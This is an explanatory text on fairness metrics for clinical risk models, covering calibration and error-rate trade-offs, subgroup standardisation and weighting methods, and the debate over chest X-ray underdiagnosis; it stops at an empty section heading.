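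Label shift is the only case that guarantees equalized odds, and the guarantee is lost if the model also uses the subgroup as an input. The following example uses numbers from Paulus and Kent (2020), *Predictably unequal*. A test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in each of two groups. The disease affects 20% of one group and 30% of the other, so a positive result means a 50% risk in the low-prevalence group and a 63% risk in the high-prevalence group. A model that uses only the test result gives everyone who tests positive the same score, about 57% if the groups are the same size. Its error rates are equal, but its scores are too high for the low-prevalence group and too low for the high-prevalence group. A model that also uses the group gives the correct 50% and 63%. If staff act on risks above 60%, this model's sensitivity is 80% in the high-prevalence group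 and zero in the other.

If the other inputs reveal a patient's subgroup, a model behaves much the same whether or not the subgroup is itself an input. In simulations with 50,000 training records per case, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding the subgroup improved predictions except under covariate shift or where the other inputs already revealed it. Sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and a gain in one often came with a loss in the other. An audit based only on sensitivity could therefore rate a better model as worse.

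Real records don't show which case applies, but comparing models with and without the subgroup as an input gives a clue. In Californian census data, adding race and ethnicity only slightly improved predictions of who earned more than $50,000, roughly as expected under covariate shift. But for nearly every group, it improved predictions of who had public health insurance.

### Why calibration and equalized odds conflict

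When prevalence differs between groups, calibration and equal error rates conflict for any imperfect model. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that such a model cannot be calibrated within each group and also give patients with the outcome the same average score in both groups, and likewise for patients without it.

Let p be a group's prevalence, m₁ the average score of its patients with the outcome, and m₀ the average score of those without. In a calibrated group the average score equals the prevalence, so

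p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which gives p = m₀ / (1 − m₁ + m₀).

Two groups with the same m₁ and m₀ must therefore have the same p. The only exception is perfect prediction, where m₁ = 1, m₀ = 0, and the fraction becomes 0/0. In the two-risk example, the patients who died had an average score of 25% in group 1 and 19% in group 2.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for models with a threshold:

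false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. With a PPV of 30% and a sensitivity of 75%, a prevalence of 20% forces a false positive rate of 44%, and a prevalence of 14% forces one of 28%. Equal PPV and equal sensitivity together rule out equal false positive rates.

The formula explains a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the Florida data had a recorded reoffence.

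Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the criteria can nearly hold at the same time when prevalences are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But equal prevalence does not ensure that the best model has equal error rates. In a group where half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, prevalence is 20%, the same as in group 1. Flagging everyone with a risk of 30% or more would catch 87.5% of this group's deaths, compared with 75% in group 1.

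Ordinary training tends to favour calibration. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that a model's average calibration error across subgroups is at most four times the square root of its excess Brier score, the amount by which its score exceeds that of the best model with the subgroup as an input. This limit falls as the excess shrinks, but when prevalence differs, the gap in average predicted risk between patients with the same outcome in different subgroups cannot shrink below a fixed amount. The guarantee is weaker for small subgroups. An excess of 0.0001 limits the average error to 4 percentage points over the whole cohort, but only to 20 points in a subgroup with 1% of the patients.

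### How AUROC and precision respond

AUROC also depends on how widely risk varies within a group, because it is easier to rank a patient who died above one who survived if their risks were far apart. If everyone in a group has a true risk of 20%, even the best model has an AUROC of 0.5. If half have a risk of 10% and half 30%, the best model reaches 0.66, and with 5% and 35% it reaches 0.73. All three groups have the same prevalence, and the model is perfectly calibrated in each.

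*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites an analysis of heart disease models in which AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. Across 364 general practices, the AUROC of QRISK2, a cardiovascular risk score, fell as the average age and the share of smokers rose. This may be because patients in practices with many older smokers all have similarly high risks, or because the predictors are less informative there. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* warns that no single test of a change in AUROC can distinguish between these explanations.

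For readmission within 30 days at Stanford, the unpenalised model that Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Readmission rates were similar in the three groups, at 4.9% to 5.8%, and average predictions were within 0.8 percentage points of the observed rates. The AUROC may have been lower for Black patients because their risks were more alike, or because the records lacked the information needed to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since the test set had only about 45 readmitted Black patients, which puts a margin of roughly ±0.09 around the 0.66.

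An AUROC for a whole cohort counts pairs of patients from different groups as well as pairs within each group, so it depends on the mix of groups. One model can have a higher AUROC than another within every group and a lower one when the groups are pooled. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reports 66 such reversals outside medicine, among scores that estimate when a language model's answers are wrong.

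Positive predictive value, which machine learning researchers call precision, depends on how risk is distributed above the threshold. It was equal across groups in the two-risk example only because every flagged patient had the same risk. If half of group 1's flagged patients had a risk of 50% instead of 30%, that group's positive predictive value would be 40%, and the model would still be perfectly calibrated.

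When an outcome is rare, many researchers prefer AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, which depends directly on prevalence. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 in any group, but an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which would be 0.20 in group 1 and 0.14 in group 2. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that when prevalences are far enough apart, the correction that most improves overall AUPRC lies within the higher-prevalence group. In their simulations of groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version of the simulation, made ranking worse in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, including MIMIC, the effect was clearer where prevalences differed more, and results were mixed elsewhere.

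### Where the premises can fail

No hospital has the best possible model, and a well-calibrated model can be far from it. A model that gave everyone in group 2 a risk of 14% would be perfectly calibrated and would flag none of them at a threshold of 30%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, in which a bank judges loan applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income. Unequal error rates can therefore occur with the best model or with a poor one. Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting patients to make subgroups comparable, but acknowledge that this may not distinguish a poor model from a difficult mix of patients.

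The recorded outcome can also be wrong more often in one subgroup than in another. A model can then be perfectly calibrated to the recorded outcome but not to the true one.

Missing patients can cause a different kind of error. If entry into the data depends only on the model's inputs, including the subgroup, as when a study recruits extra older patients, the best model for those data remains calibrated for the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, the model's predicted odds are wrong by the same factor in every subgroup. For example, if the data include 80% of the patients who die but 40% of those who survive, the odds of death double. Patients with a true risk of 10% then get a score of 18%, and those with a true risk of 30% get 46%, whichever subgroup they are in.

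When a person's inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and the subgroup, the model's errors differ between subgroups. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of the people with it in one group and 25% in the other. At those rates, people with a true risk of 30% would get a score of 21% in the first group and 12% in the second. Internal validation could not reveal the problem, because the model would be perfectly calibrated in both groups on held-out patients from the same data.

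Ordinary inclusion rules can distort subgroup comparisons. The 48-hour rule that Uddin and colleagues used causes no bias for their stated target population. But if someone applied the results to all admissions, the absence of the excluded patients would distort subgroup comparisons if one subgroup tended to arrive later in its illness and die sooner.

### Whether accuracy serves patients

Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings in which higher-risk patients benefit more from treatment and everyone who qualifies can be treated. Paulus and Kent draw a similar line between polar and non-polar predictions. A prediction is polar if one end of the scale always brings something patients want or fear, such as a donor organ or involuntary commitment. Predicting risk for a statin decision is non-polar, because patient and doctor both want an accurate number and an inflated score helps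 nobody. If a hospital programme has only ten places, flagging one patient displaces another, and accurate risks do not settle who should get a place.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal benefit. The calculator UTICalc helps doctors decide which feverish young children need a catheter to test for a urinary infection. In 2022 its developers removed race as an input and added fever duration and previous infections. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version had more equal sensitivity between Black and other children. They used a decision tree to estimate the value of the care that would follow from each version. The difference in value between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average was 0.95, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

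This is weak evidence that patients gained nothing. The difference roughly halved, and the reported standard deviation of the change, 0.0027, is hard to reconcile with that p-value. The values also come from monetary costs, which may not capture how unpleasant a catheter is for a small child. But the study shows that many decisions can change while the estimated benefit barely does. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

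### When unequal care causes unequal risk

Some causes of differences in true risk are unjust. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute part of the difference between racial and ethnic groups to unequal exposure to social conditions that affect health. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah place more emphasis on injustice, pointing to structural racism and inequities in housing, education and employment, which affect who gets care and how good it is. Fairness criteria use only predictions, outcomes and group membership, so they do not account for why risk differs. On this view, differences in the distribution of risk can explain a gap in error rates, but they do not justify it.

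How much this matters depends on what staff do with the scores. If flagged patients get extra care, an accurate model directs more of it to a subgroup that poor care has made sicker. At the hospital where 80% of group 2 had a 30% risk, staff would flag 80% of that group. But if doctors use a high predicted risk of death to decide that further treatment is futile, accuracy can make the harm worse. Paulus and Kent describe how this could happen in intensive care. Patients at hospitals with lower-quality care die more often, so a model trained on many hospitals may give higher risks to the kinds of patients those hospitals treat. Doctors then withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, and more of them die. To inform this decision, the model would need to predict death under ideal care, which the records do not contain.

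Unequal care can also limit what the best model can do, because a model can use only the recorded data. Suppose that a blood test separates patients with a 10% risk of death from those with a 30% risk, and that doctors order it routinely for group 1 but rarely for group 2. For untested patients in group 2, the most accurate score available is their average risk of 14%, so a threshold of 30% misses all of their deaths. The model is still calibrated, and more training data of the same kind would not change the result. If doctors ordered the test for everyone in group 2, the same threshold would catch 43% of the group's deaths.

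## Adjusting subgroup comparisons for age and illness

A model can work equally well for Black and White patients at every age and still miss more deaths among Black patients, if the Black patients who die are younger and the model is worse at predicting deaths in younger patients. Age confounds the comparison because it is linked to both ethnic group and the model's errors. Illness at admission can do the same. Researchers can adjust for these differences, but every method rests on assumptions, and adjustment can also remove the inequality an auditor set out to find.

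### How the age mix creates or hides a gap

Suppose that a model misses 30% of deaths among patients under 65 and 10% among patients aged 65 and over, and that these rates are the same for Black and White patients. At one hospital, 80% of the White patients who died and 40% of the Black patients who died were 65 or over. The overall miss rates (false negative rates) are then:

- White: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%
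- Black: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

The 8-point gap equals the 40-point difference in age mix multiplied by the 20-point difference in miss rates between the age bands. At a second hospital, 60% of deaths in each group occur at 65 or over, and the same model misses 18% of deaths in each group, so there is no gap.

This is consistent with the rule that a pure demographic shift leaves every gap unchanged. The shift between these hospitals is not pure when the subgroups are Black and White patients, because the ages within each subgroup differ between the hospitals. If patients are instead divided into the four combinations of ethnic group and age band, the shift is pure for missed deaths, and each subgroup has the same miss rate at both hospitals.

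The age mix can also reverse a gap, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Here the model is worse for Black patients in both age bands but looks better for them overall:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths missed, under 65 | 30% | 32% |
| Deaths missed, 65 and over | 10% | 12% |
| Share of deaths at 65 and over | 40% | 90% |
| Deaths missed overall | 22% | 14% |

Error rates vary with age in real models, though not always this much. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) describes a model that predicts when intensive care patients will need catecholamines, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its sensitivity was 80% for patients under 53 and 87% for those aged 76 and over. False alarms also rose, from 29% to 44%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.83 and 0.82). At these sensitivities, moving 40% of the cases from the oldest band to the youngest would lower a subgroup's sensitivity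 by about 3 points, and age alone could not produce a gap above 7 points.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the outcome rate rose from 27% to 60% across the age bands, while the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with differences in the patients, but not as proof that those differences caused it.

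Adjusting for age alone may leave much of the confounding in place. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used decision trees to search for subgroups in which clinical risk models did unusually well or badly. Age, female sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class (a bedside grade of heart failure after a heart attack) came up repeatedly in the subgroup definitions, most of which used three or more variables.

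### Direct standardisation

Standardisation recomputes each subgroup's result as if all subgroups had the same mix of some other characteristic, V, such as age.

1. Divide V into bands.
2. Calculate the miss rate in every band, separately for each subgroup.
3. Choose a reference mix, P₀(v), the share of deaths in each band. Use the same mix for every subgroup.
4. Average each subgroup's band rates, using the reference mix as weights:

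standardised miss rate in subgroup a = sum over bands v of P₀(v) × miss rate in subgroup a and band v.

With a reference mix in which 60% of deaths occur at 65 or over, the two examples become:

| | White, raw | Black, raw | White, standardised | Black, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same miss rates at each age | 14% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Reversal | 22% | 14% | 18% | 20% |

The gap disappears in the first example. In the reversal, the model now looks 2 points worse for Black patients, which matches the gap in each age band.

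A miss rate is an average over deaths, so adjusting it for age requires weighting the age bands by a reference mix of deaths. Equalising the ages of all patients is not enough. Suppose that a White group and a Black group each have 1,000 patients, half of them 65 or over. In both groups 20% of the older patients die, but among younger patients 5% of the White group and 10% of the Black group die. Older patients then account for 80% of White deaths and 67% of Black deaths. If the model misses 30% of deaths among younger patients and 10% among older patients in both groups, it misses 14% of White deaths and 17% of Black deaths overall, even though the two groups have the same age mix. For a false positive rate, the analyst needs the mix of survivors.

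AUROC is harder to standardise because it compares pairs of patients. At the symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to standardise the c-statistic, another name for the AUROC, across studies. They aimed to separate the effect of a different patient mix from the effect of model coefficients that are wrong for the new setting.

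### Weighting towards a target population

Bands become unworkable with many variables. Five age bands, two sexes and ten blood tests with three levels each give 590,490 combinations, most of them empty. Importance weighting avoids the bands by letting some patients count for more than others. A patient's weight is

w(v) = P₀(v) / Pₐ(v),

the share of such patients in the reference mix divided by their share in the patient's own subgroup. At the first hospital, with the 60% reference mix, an older White death has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and a younger one 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weights for Black deaths are 1.5 and 0.67. Of 100 White deaths, the model missed 8 older and 6 younger patients, and 8 × 0.75 + 6 × 2 = 18, which is the standardised rate.

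When V includes many variables, a second model can estimate the weights. The analyst pools the evaluation cohort with records from the target population and trains a classifier to predict which source each record came from. If the classifier gives a record a 75% chance of coming from the target population, the record's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) uses this technique, called inverse-odds weighting, to estimate how a model will perform in a population with no recorded outcomes. A hospital could therefore estimate a model's performance on its own mix of patients before using it. The paper estimates weights separately on the training and test data to keep the evaluation independent of the training.

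Weighting towards a target population is different from adjusting for age, though the arithmetic is the same. To forecast the gap at another hospital, an analyst weights each racial group to match the same group at that hospital. Suppose that older patients account for 90% of Black deaths and 40% of White deaths there. The miss rates from the first example then give a forecast of 12% for Black patients and 22% for White patients, a 10-point gap in the opposite direction. To adjust for age, the analyst weights both groups to a single age mix, and the gap is zero.

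Alternatively, the analyst can fit a regression model of the errors, with age, illness and subgroup as inputs, to estimate the effect of subgroup. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, note that such models can handle groups with different mixes but often make strong assumptions about the data. Regression also separates factors poorly when they nearly always occur together. If almost all of a hospital's uninsured patients arrive by ambulance, and few other patients do, the analyst cannot tell from the data which of the two factors makes the clinical model fail.

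### Resampling a balanced test set

An analyst can also build a new test set with the desired mix. For the age example, this means randomly drawing 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients who died, with 600 of each aged 65 or over. The draws are made with replacement, so the same patient can appear several times. On average, the miss rates are the same as with standardisation. This method is convenient because ordinary software can then compute any measure or plot any curve. Glocker, Jones and colleagues used it to balance race, age and disease prevalence in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023).

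Copies of a patient created by resampling add no information. In one of the chest X-ray comparisons, the 95% interval for Black patients' true positive rate narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82 after resampling. The underlying patients were the same, so most of the added precision is probably not real. A safer way to calculate the margin of error is to repeat the whole process many times, each time starting from a fresh random sample of the original patients.

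### Comparing a subgroup with a reweighted cohort

Pfohl and colleagues keep each subgroup as it is and reweight the rest of the comparison. For subgroup a:

1. Estimate P(A = a | V) for every patient in the cohort, which is the probability that someone with those values of V belongs to subgroup a.
2. Use these probabilities as weights and calculate the measure over the whole cohort. Call the result Mₐ.
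3. Subtract it from the subgroup's own result: Tₐ = result in subgroup a − Mₐ.

Mₐ is the result expected for the subgroup if only V affected the result. In an example with 1,000 Black and 1,000 White deaths at the first hospital, Black patients account for 400 of the 1,200 older deaths and 600 of the 800 younger ones. The weights are therefore 1/3 for older patients and 3/4 for younger ones. Across both races, the model missed 120 older and 240 younger patients. The weighted miss rate is (120 × 1/3 + 240 × 3/4) / (1,200 × 1/3 + 800 × 3/4) = 220/1,000, or 22%. The actual miss rate among Black patients is also 22%, so T is zero.

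In the reversal, again with 1,000 deaths in each group, Mₐ for Black patients is 13.3% and the actual figure is 14%, so T = 0.7 points. The sign is right, but T is smaller than the 2-point gap at each age because Black patients are part of the cohort they are compared with. With 200 Black and 1,800 White deaths, T would be 1.6 points, so T is better for detecting a gap than for measuring its size.

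The null hypothesis is that among patients with the same V, the score R and the outcome Y have the same joint distribution in every subgroup A. This conditional independence is written {R, Y} ⊥ A | V. If T is clearly different from zero, the hypothesis is false. The age example includes only patients who died, so the hypothesis there is that among patients of the same age, the chance of a miss does not depend on ethnic group. T can be zero even when the hypothesis is false, because a worse result at one age can cancel a better one at another.

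What the test can reveal depends on the choice of V:

| V | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs, if they exclude the subgroup | Patients with the same inputs face the same risk in every subgroup |
| The model's score | A given score means the same risk in every subgroup |
| The outcome | Patients with the same outcome have the same spread of scores in every subgroup |

The best possible model generally has unequal error rates across subgroups, and controlling for the right variable V can account for the differences. Controlling for the inputs works when subgroups differ only in their inputs. Controlling for the outcome works when subgroups differ only in prevalence and the model does not use subgroup membership. When the best model does use subgroup membership, controlling for its score always works. Simulations by Pfohl and colleagues mostly matched these predictions.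 In the Californian census data, controlling for the inputs explained more of the differences between ethnic groups for models predicting income than for models predicting public insurance coverage.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Standardisation shows how much of a gap remains after adjustment. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the whole gap into parts. Its method is meant to explain why a model does worse on new data than on its training data, but it can also compare two subgroups.

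The method needs a shared mix, S, that gives most weight to kinds of patient who are common in both populations. If p(v) and q(v) are the shares of band v in the two populations, S(v) is proportional to p(v)q(v) / (p(v) + q(v)). At the first hospital, older patients make up 64% of deaths in S. The gap is then the sum of the changes from three steps: moving from the first population's mix to S, switching to the second population's error rates while keeping the mix at S, and moving from S to the second population's mix.

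| | Same miss rates at each age | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| White miss rate | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Change from White mix to shared mix | +3.2 points | −7.3 points |
| Change from White to Black rates at the same ages | 0 | +2.0 points |
| Change from shared mix to Black mix | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Black miss rate | 22.0% | 14.0% |

Cai and colleagues treat the two mix steps as similar in practice because the method divides the effect between them somewhat arbitrarily. A claim about unequal treatment depends on the middle step.

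The parts can also suggest a remedy. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict employment from census data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. The method attributed most of the model's poor results in the general population to the different mix of people, with a sizeable part arising in the move to the shared mix. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the loss came mainly from people unlike those in training, and collecting data on older adults raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question with a framework that first looks for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply and then for the variables that explain the drop.

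### What the methods need

All of these methods need overlap. If the evaluation cohort includes no Black patients over 85, no weighting can estimate how often the model misses their deaths. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) formally states that every combination of characteristics in the target population must have a positive probability of appearing in the source data. This is hard to check with many variables. The shared mix of Cai and colleagues avoids the problem by giving no weight to bands found in only one population, but the result then describes only the kinds of patient found in both.

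Thin overlap between groups also makes weighted estimates unstable. If 1% of the patients over 85 are Black, weighting Black patients to match the whole cohort gives each Black patient over 85 a weight of 100, compared with 1 in an age band where everyone is Black. Pfohl and colleagues' statistic, T, is more stable because its weights are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

The analyst also needs enough patients after weighting. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

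(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the reversal, suppose 100 Black patients died, 90 of them older. To match the reference mix of 60% older patients, the 10 younger deaths each get a weight of 4 and the 90 older ones a weight of 0.67. This reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 100² / 200 = 50. The margin of error around the Black miss rate grows from about ±7 points to ±12, far more than the 2-point gap the adjustment revealed. The hospital would need many more deaths in its data to establish that the gap is real.

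Adjustment requires the relevant variables to be in the records. Age and sex nearly always are, but the recorded severity of illness often depends on which tests doctors chose to order.

### When adjustment removes the injustice

The arithmetic of the first example also applies if the two bands are defined by access to a regular doctor instead of age. Suppose the model misses 30% of deaths among patients who had no regular doctor before admission, because their records are sparse, and 10% among the rest. If 60% of the Black patients who died and 20% of the White patients who died had no regular doctor, the miss rates are again 22% and 14%, and standardisation again eliminates the gap. But an auditor who reported "no gap after adjustment" would have removed the effect of unequal access to care, which may be the main reason to worry about the model.

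Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that might do worse for one gender because it performs poorly on hairstyles more common in that gender. They consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is real. But ignoring hairstyle would make the cause harder to find.

One reply is that a study should report both raw and adjusted gaps, because the raw gap shows which patients bear the model's errors and the adjusted gap helps to show why. Reporting both doesn't settle what to call unfair. Another reply is to adjust only for characteristics that affect illness for biological reasons, and not for those that reflect unequal access. This requires a judgement about causes, which is hard even for age. If Black patients die younger partly because of poor care earlier in life, the age mix of deaths is partly a product of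 inequality.

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested a model that estimates whether spots on a lung scan are cancerous. At a threshold that correctly cleared 90% of scans without cancer, it detected 39% of cancers in Black participants and 69% in White participants. To see whether clinical differences accounted for this gap, the researchers identified risk factors that were more common in one group and measured performance again while isolating those factors. The available factors did not explain it, so the researchers concluded that the gap might count as unfair bias.

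Only 28 of the 581 scans with cancer came from Black participants, so dividing them by risk factor leaves little chance of detecting an explanation. The trial that supplied the data also selected participants by smoking history, admitting only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. Black Americans are less likely to meet that criterion, although Black men have a higher risk of lung cancer than other men. Comparisons within the trial therefore don't cover the people it excluded.

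### A poor model can pass the test

Pfohl and colleagues point out that if subgroups differ only in their inputs, any model that does not use subgroup membership passes the test that controls for those inputs, however bad its predictions are.

In the age example, the 30% miss rate under 65 might be unavoidable, or it might result from training on too few young patients. Suppose a better model missed only 15% of deaths in that group. The miss rate would fall from 22% to 13% for Black patients and from 14% to 11% for White patients, a reduction three times as large for Black patients. The age-adjusted gap is zero for both models, so an adjusted gap of zero does not show that the raw gap cannot be narrowed. The most direct check is to improve the model for the band where it does worst, for instance by adding patients or inputs, and see whether the errors fall.

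### Differences that nobody recorded

A gap that remains after adjustment may come from the model or from a difference between patients that is missing from the records. Cai and colleagues showed the effect of a missing variable by deliberately leaving education out of their employment data. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so part of the apparent change in that relationship was due to the difference in education between the states.

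An unrecorded difference can also hide a gap, and the problem is worse for forecasts in a new population. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) explains that such forecasts assume patients with the same inputs face the same risk in both populations, which can't be tested without outcomes from the target population. A sensitivity analysis shows how strong a violation of this assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the reversal example, suppose that at every age the model's miss rate is 35 points higher for sudden deaths than for other deaths. If sudden deaths made up about 6 percentage points more of the Black deaths than of the White deaths in each age band, that difference would account for the entire 2-point gap. A difference that small is plausible, so the evidence of bias would be weak.

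None of these methods can correct errors in the outcome itself. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling cannot correct wrong labels, which would require labeling the data again.

### Choosing the reference population

In the reversal, the choice of reference mix did not change the size of the gap, because the gap was 2 points in both bands. The choice can change the size when the gap differs between bands, for example if the model misses 30% of younger and 10% of older White deaths, but 40% of younger and 8% of older Black deaths.

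| Share of deaths at 65 and over in the reference mix | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 90% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

The model looks worse for Black patients with one reference and slightly better with the other. The comparison reverses when older patients make up more than five-sixths of the deaths in the reference. An analyst could therefore choose a reference that gives the result they want.

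Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared mix and found that their conclusions changed little, but every mix they compared concentrates on the overlap between two populations. A reference mix taken from a national census could be much further from that overlap. The choice of reference is easiest to defend when analysts use the population the model will serve and fix it before they see the results. They can also publish the miss rate and number of deaths in every band, so another hospital can apply its own age mix.

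## The dispute over underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that models wrongly classify ill patients as healthy more often when the patients are young, female, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. Critics replied in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, that the study had not separated bias in the models from differences between the patients and errors in the data. Their objections apply to any audit that compares error rates at one threshold on held-out patients.

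### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections: 371,858 images from MIMIC-CXR, 223,648 from CheXpert, and 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, which comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained another network on all three combined. They split each collection at random into training, tuning and test images, and kept each patient's images in the same part.

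The study concerns one label, "no finding". Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and an image counts as "no finding" if the software marked no disease as definitely present. An X-ray could therefore count as healthy even if its report called pneumonia uncertain.

Because the model predicts the absence of disease, the error rates swap their usual meanings. A false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, so the false positive rate for "no finding" is the underdiagnosis rate. The false negative rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model calls ill, is the overdiagnosis rate. The paper puts more weight on underdiagnosis because of its consequences in triage. If a hospital uses the model to decide who sees a doctor first, an ill patient with a "no finding" result goes to the back of the queue.

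They applied the same threshold to every patient, choosing the one with the highest F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. In the Boston data, the only collection with ethnic group and insurance type, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often more common still among patients in two of these groups. The highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Around 100,000 of the Boston images, from people who went only to the emergency department, had no data on ethnic group or insurance.

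In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues), describes the difference between women and men there as slight. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the NIH result may be due to small numbers and to unusual patients, since the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

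Groups with high underdiagnosis rates usually had low overdiagnosis rates. According to the paper, this pattern pointed to selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. Some of the same groups did better on a third measure, the share of patients the model called healthy who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. The paper explains this by prevalence, because fewer young patients are ill.

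### Age and prevalence as rival explanations

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, named three differences between subgroups that could produce these results: population shift, which here means an uneven mix of ethnic groups and ages, prevalence shift, and annotation shift. In CheXpert, the share of women with "no finding" depends heavily on age:

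| Women in CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that with differences this large, a single threshold should be expected to produce more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in the healthier group.

This assumes that the model can tell how old a patient is, since a difference in prevalence alone leaves error rates equal when the model does not use the subgroup. Networks can in fact estimate age from an X-ray, and the most accurate model would use it. Suppose that X-rays look clear, doubtful or abnormal. Among healthy patients 50% look clear, 40% doubtful and 10% abnormal, and among ill patients 5%, 20% and 75%, whatever their age. With the prevalences for Black women in CheXpert and a threshold of 30%, the best possible model gives:

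| | Over 40 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "no finding" if the X-ray looks clear | 50% | 73% |
| Chance of "no finding" if it looks doubtful | 17% | 35% |
| Ill patients called healthy | 5% | 25% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those called healthy who are ill | 50% | 51% |

Younger women are underdiagnosed five times as often, and the two error rates move in opposite directions, as in the 2021 study. Yet the model makes the best possible use of every image. The inverse pattern therefore rules out random error as the explanation but does not show that the model is flawed. The dispute resembles the one over COMPAS, where the two sides also chose different error measures.

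Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) state their objection in the title of their paper, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Age is an obvious possible confounder. In the samples that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) drew from the two main collections for *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the mean age was 66 for White and 61 for Black patients in Boston, and 64 and 56 at Stanford. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, because age confounded that group's results so strongly, but they did not adjust the other comparisons for age.

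Differences in the kinds of illness each group has can also confound the comparison. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were less likely than other ill patients to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and more likely to have a lung lesion. In the Boston sample that Glocker and colleagues used, effusions account for about 38% of White patients' images with disease and 27% of Black patients'. If effusions are easier to recognise as disease, a model that read each kind of illness equally well in both groups would still call ill Black patients healthy more often.

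### When the test data share the training data's errors

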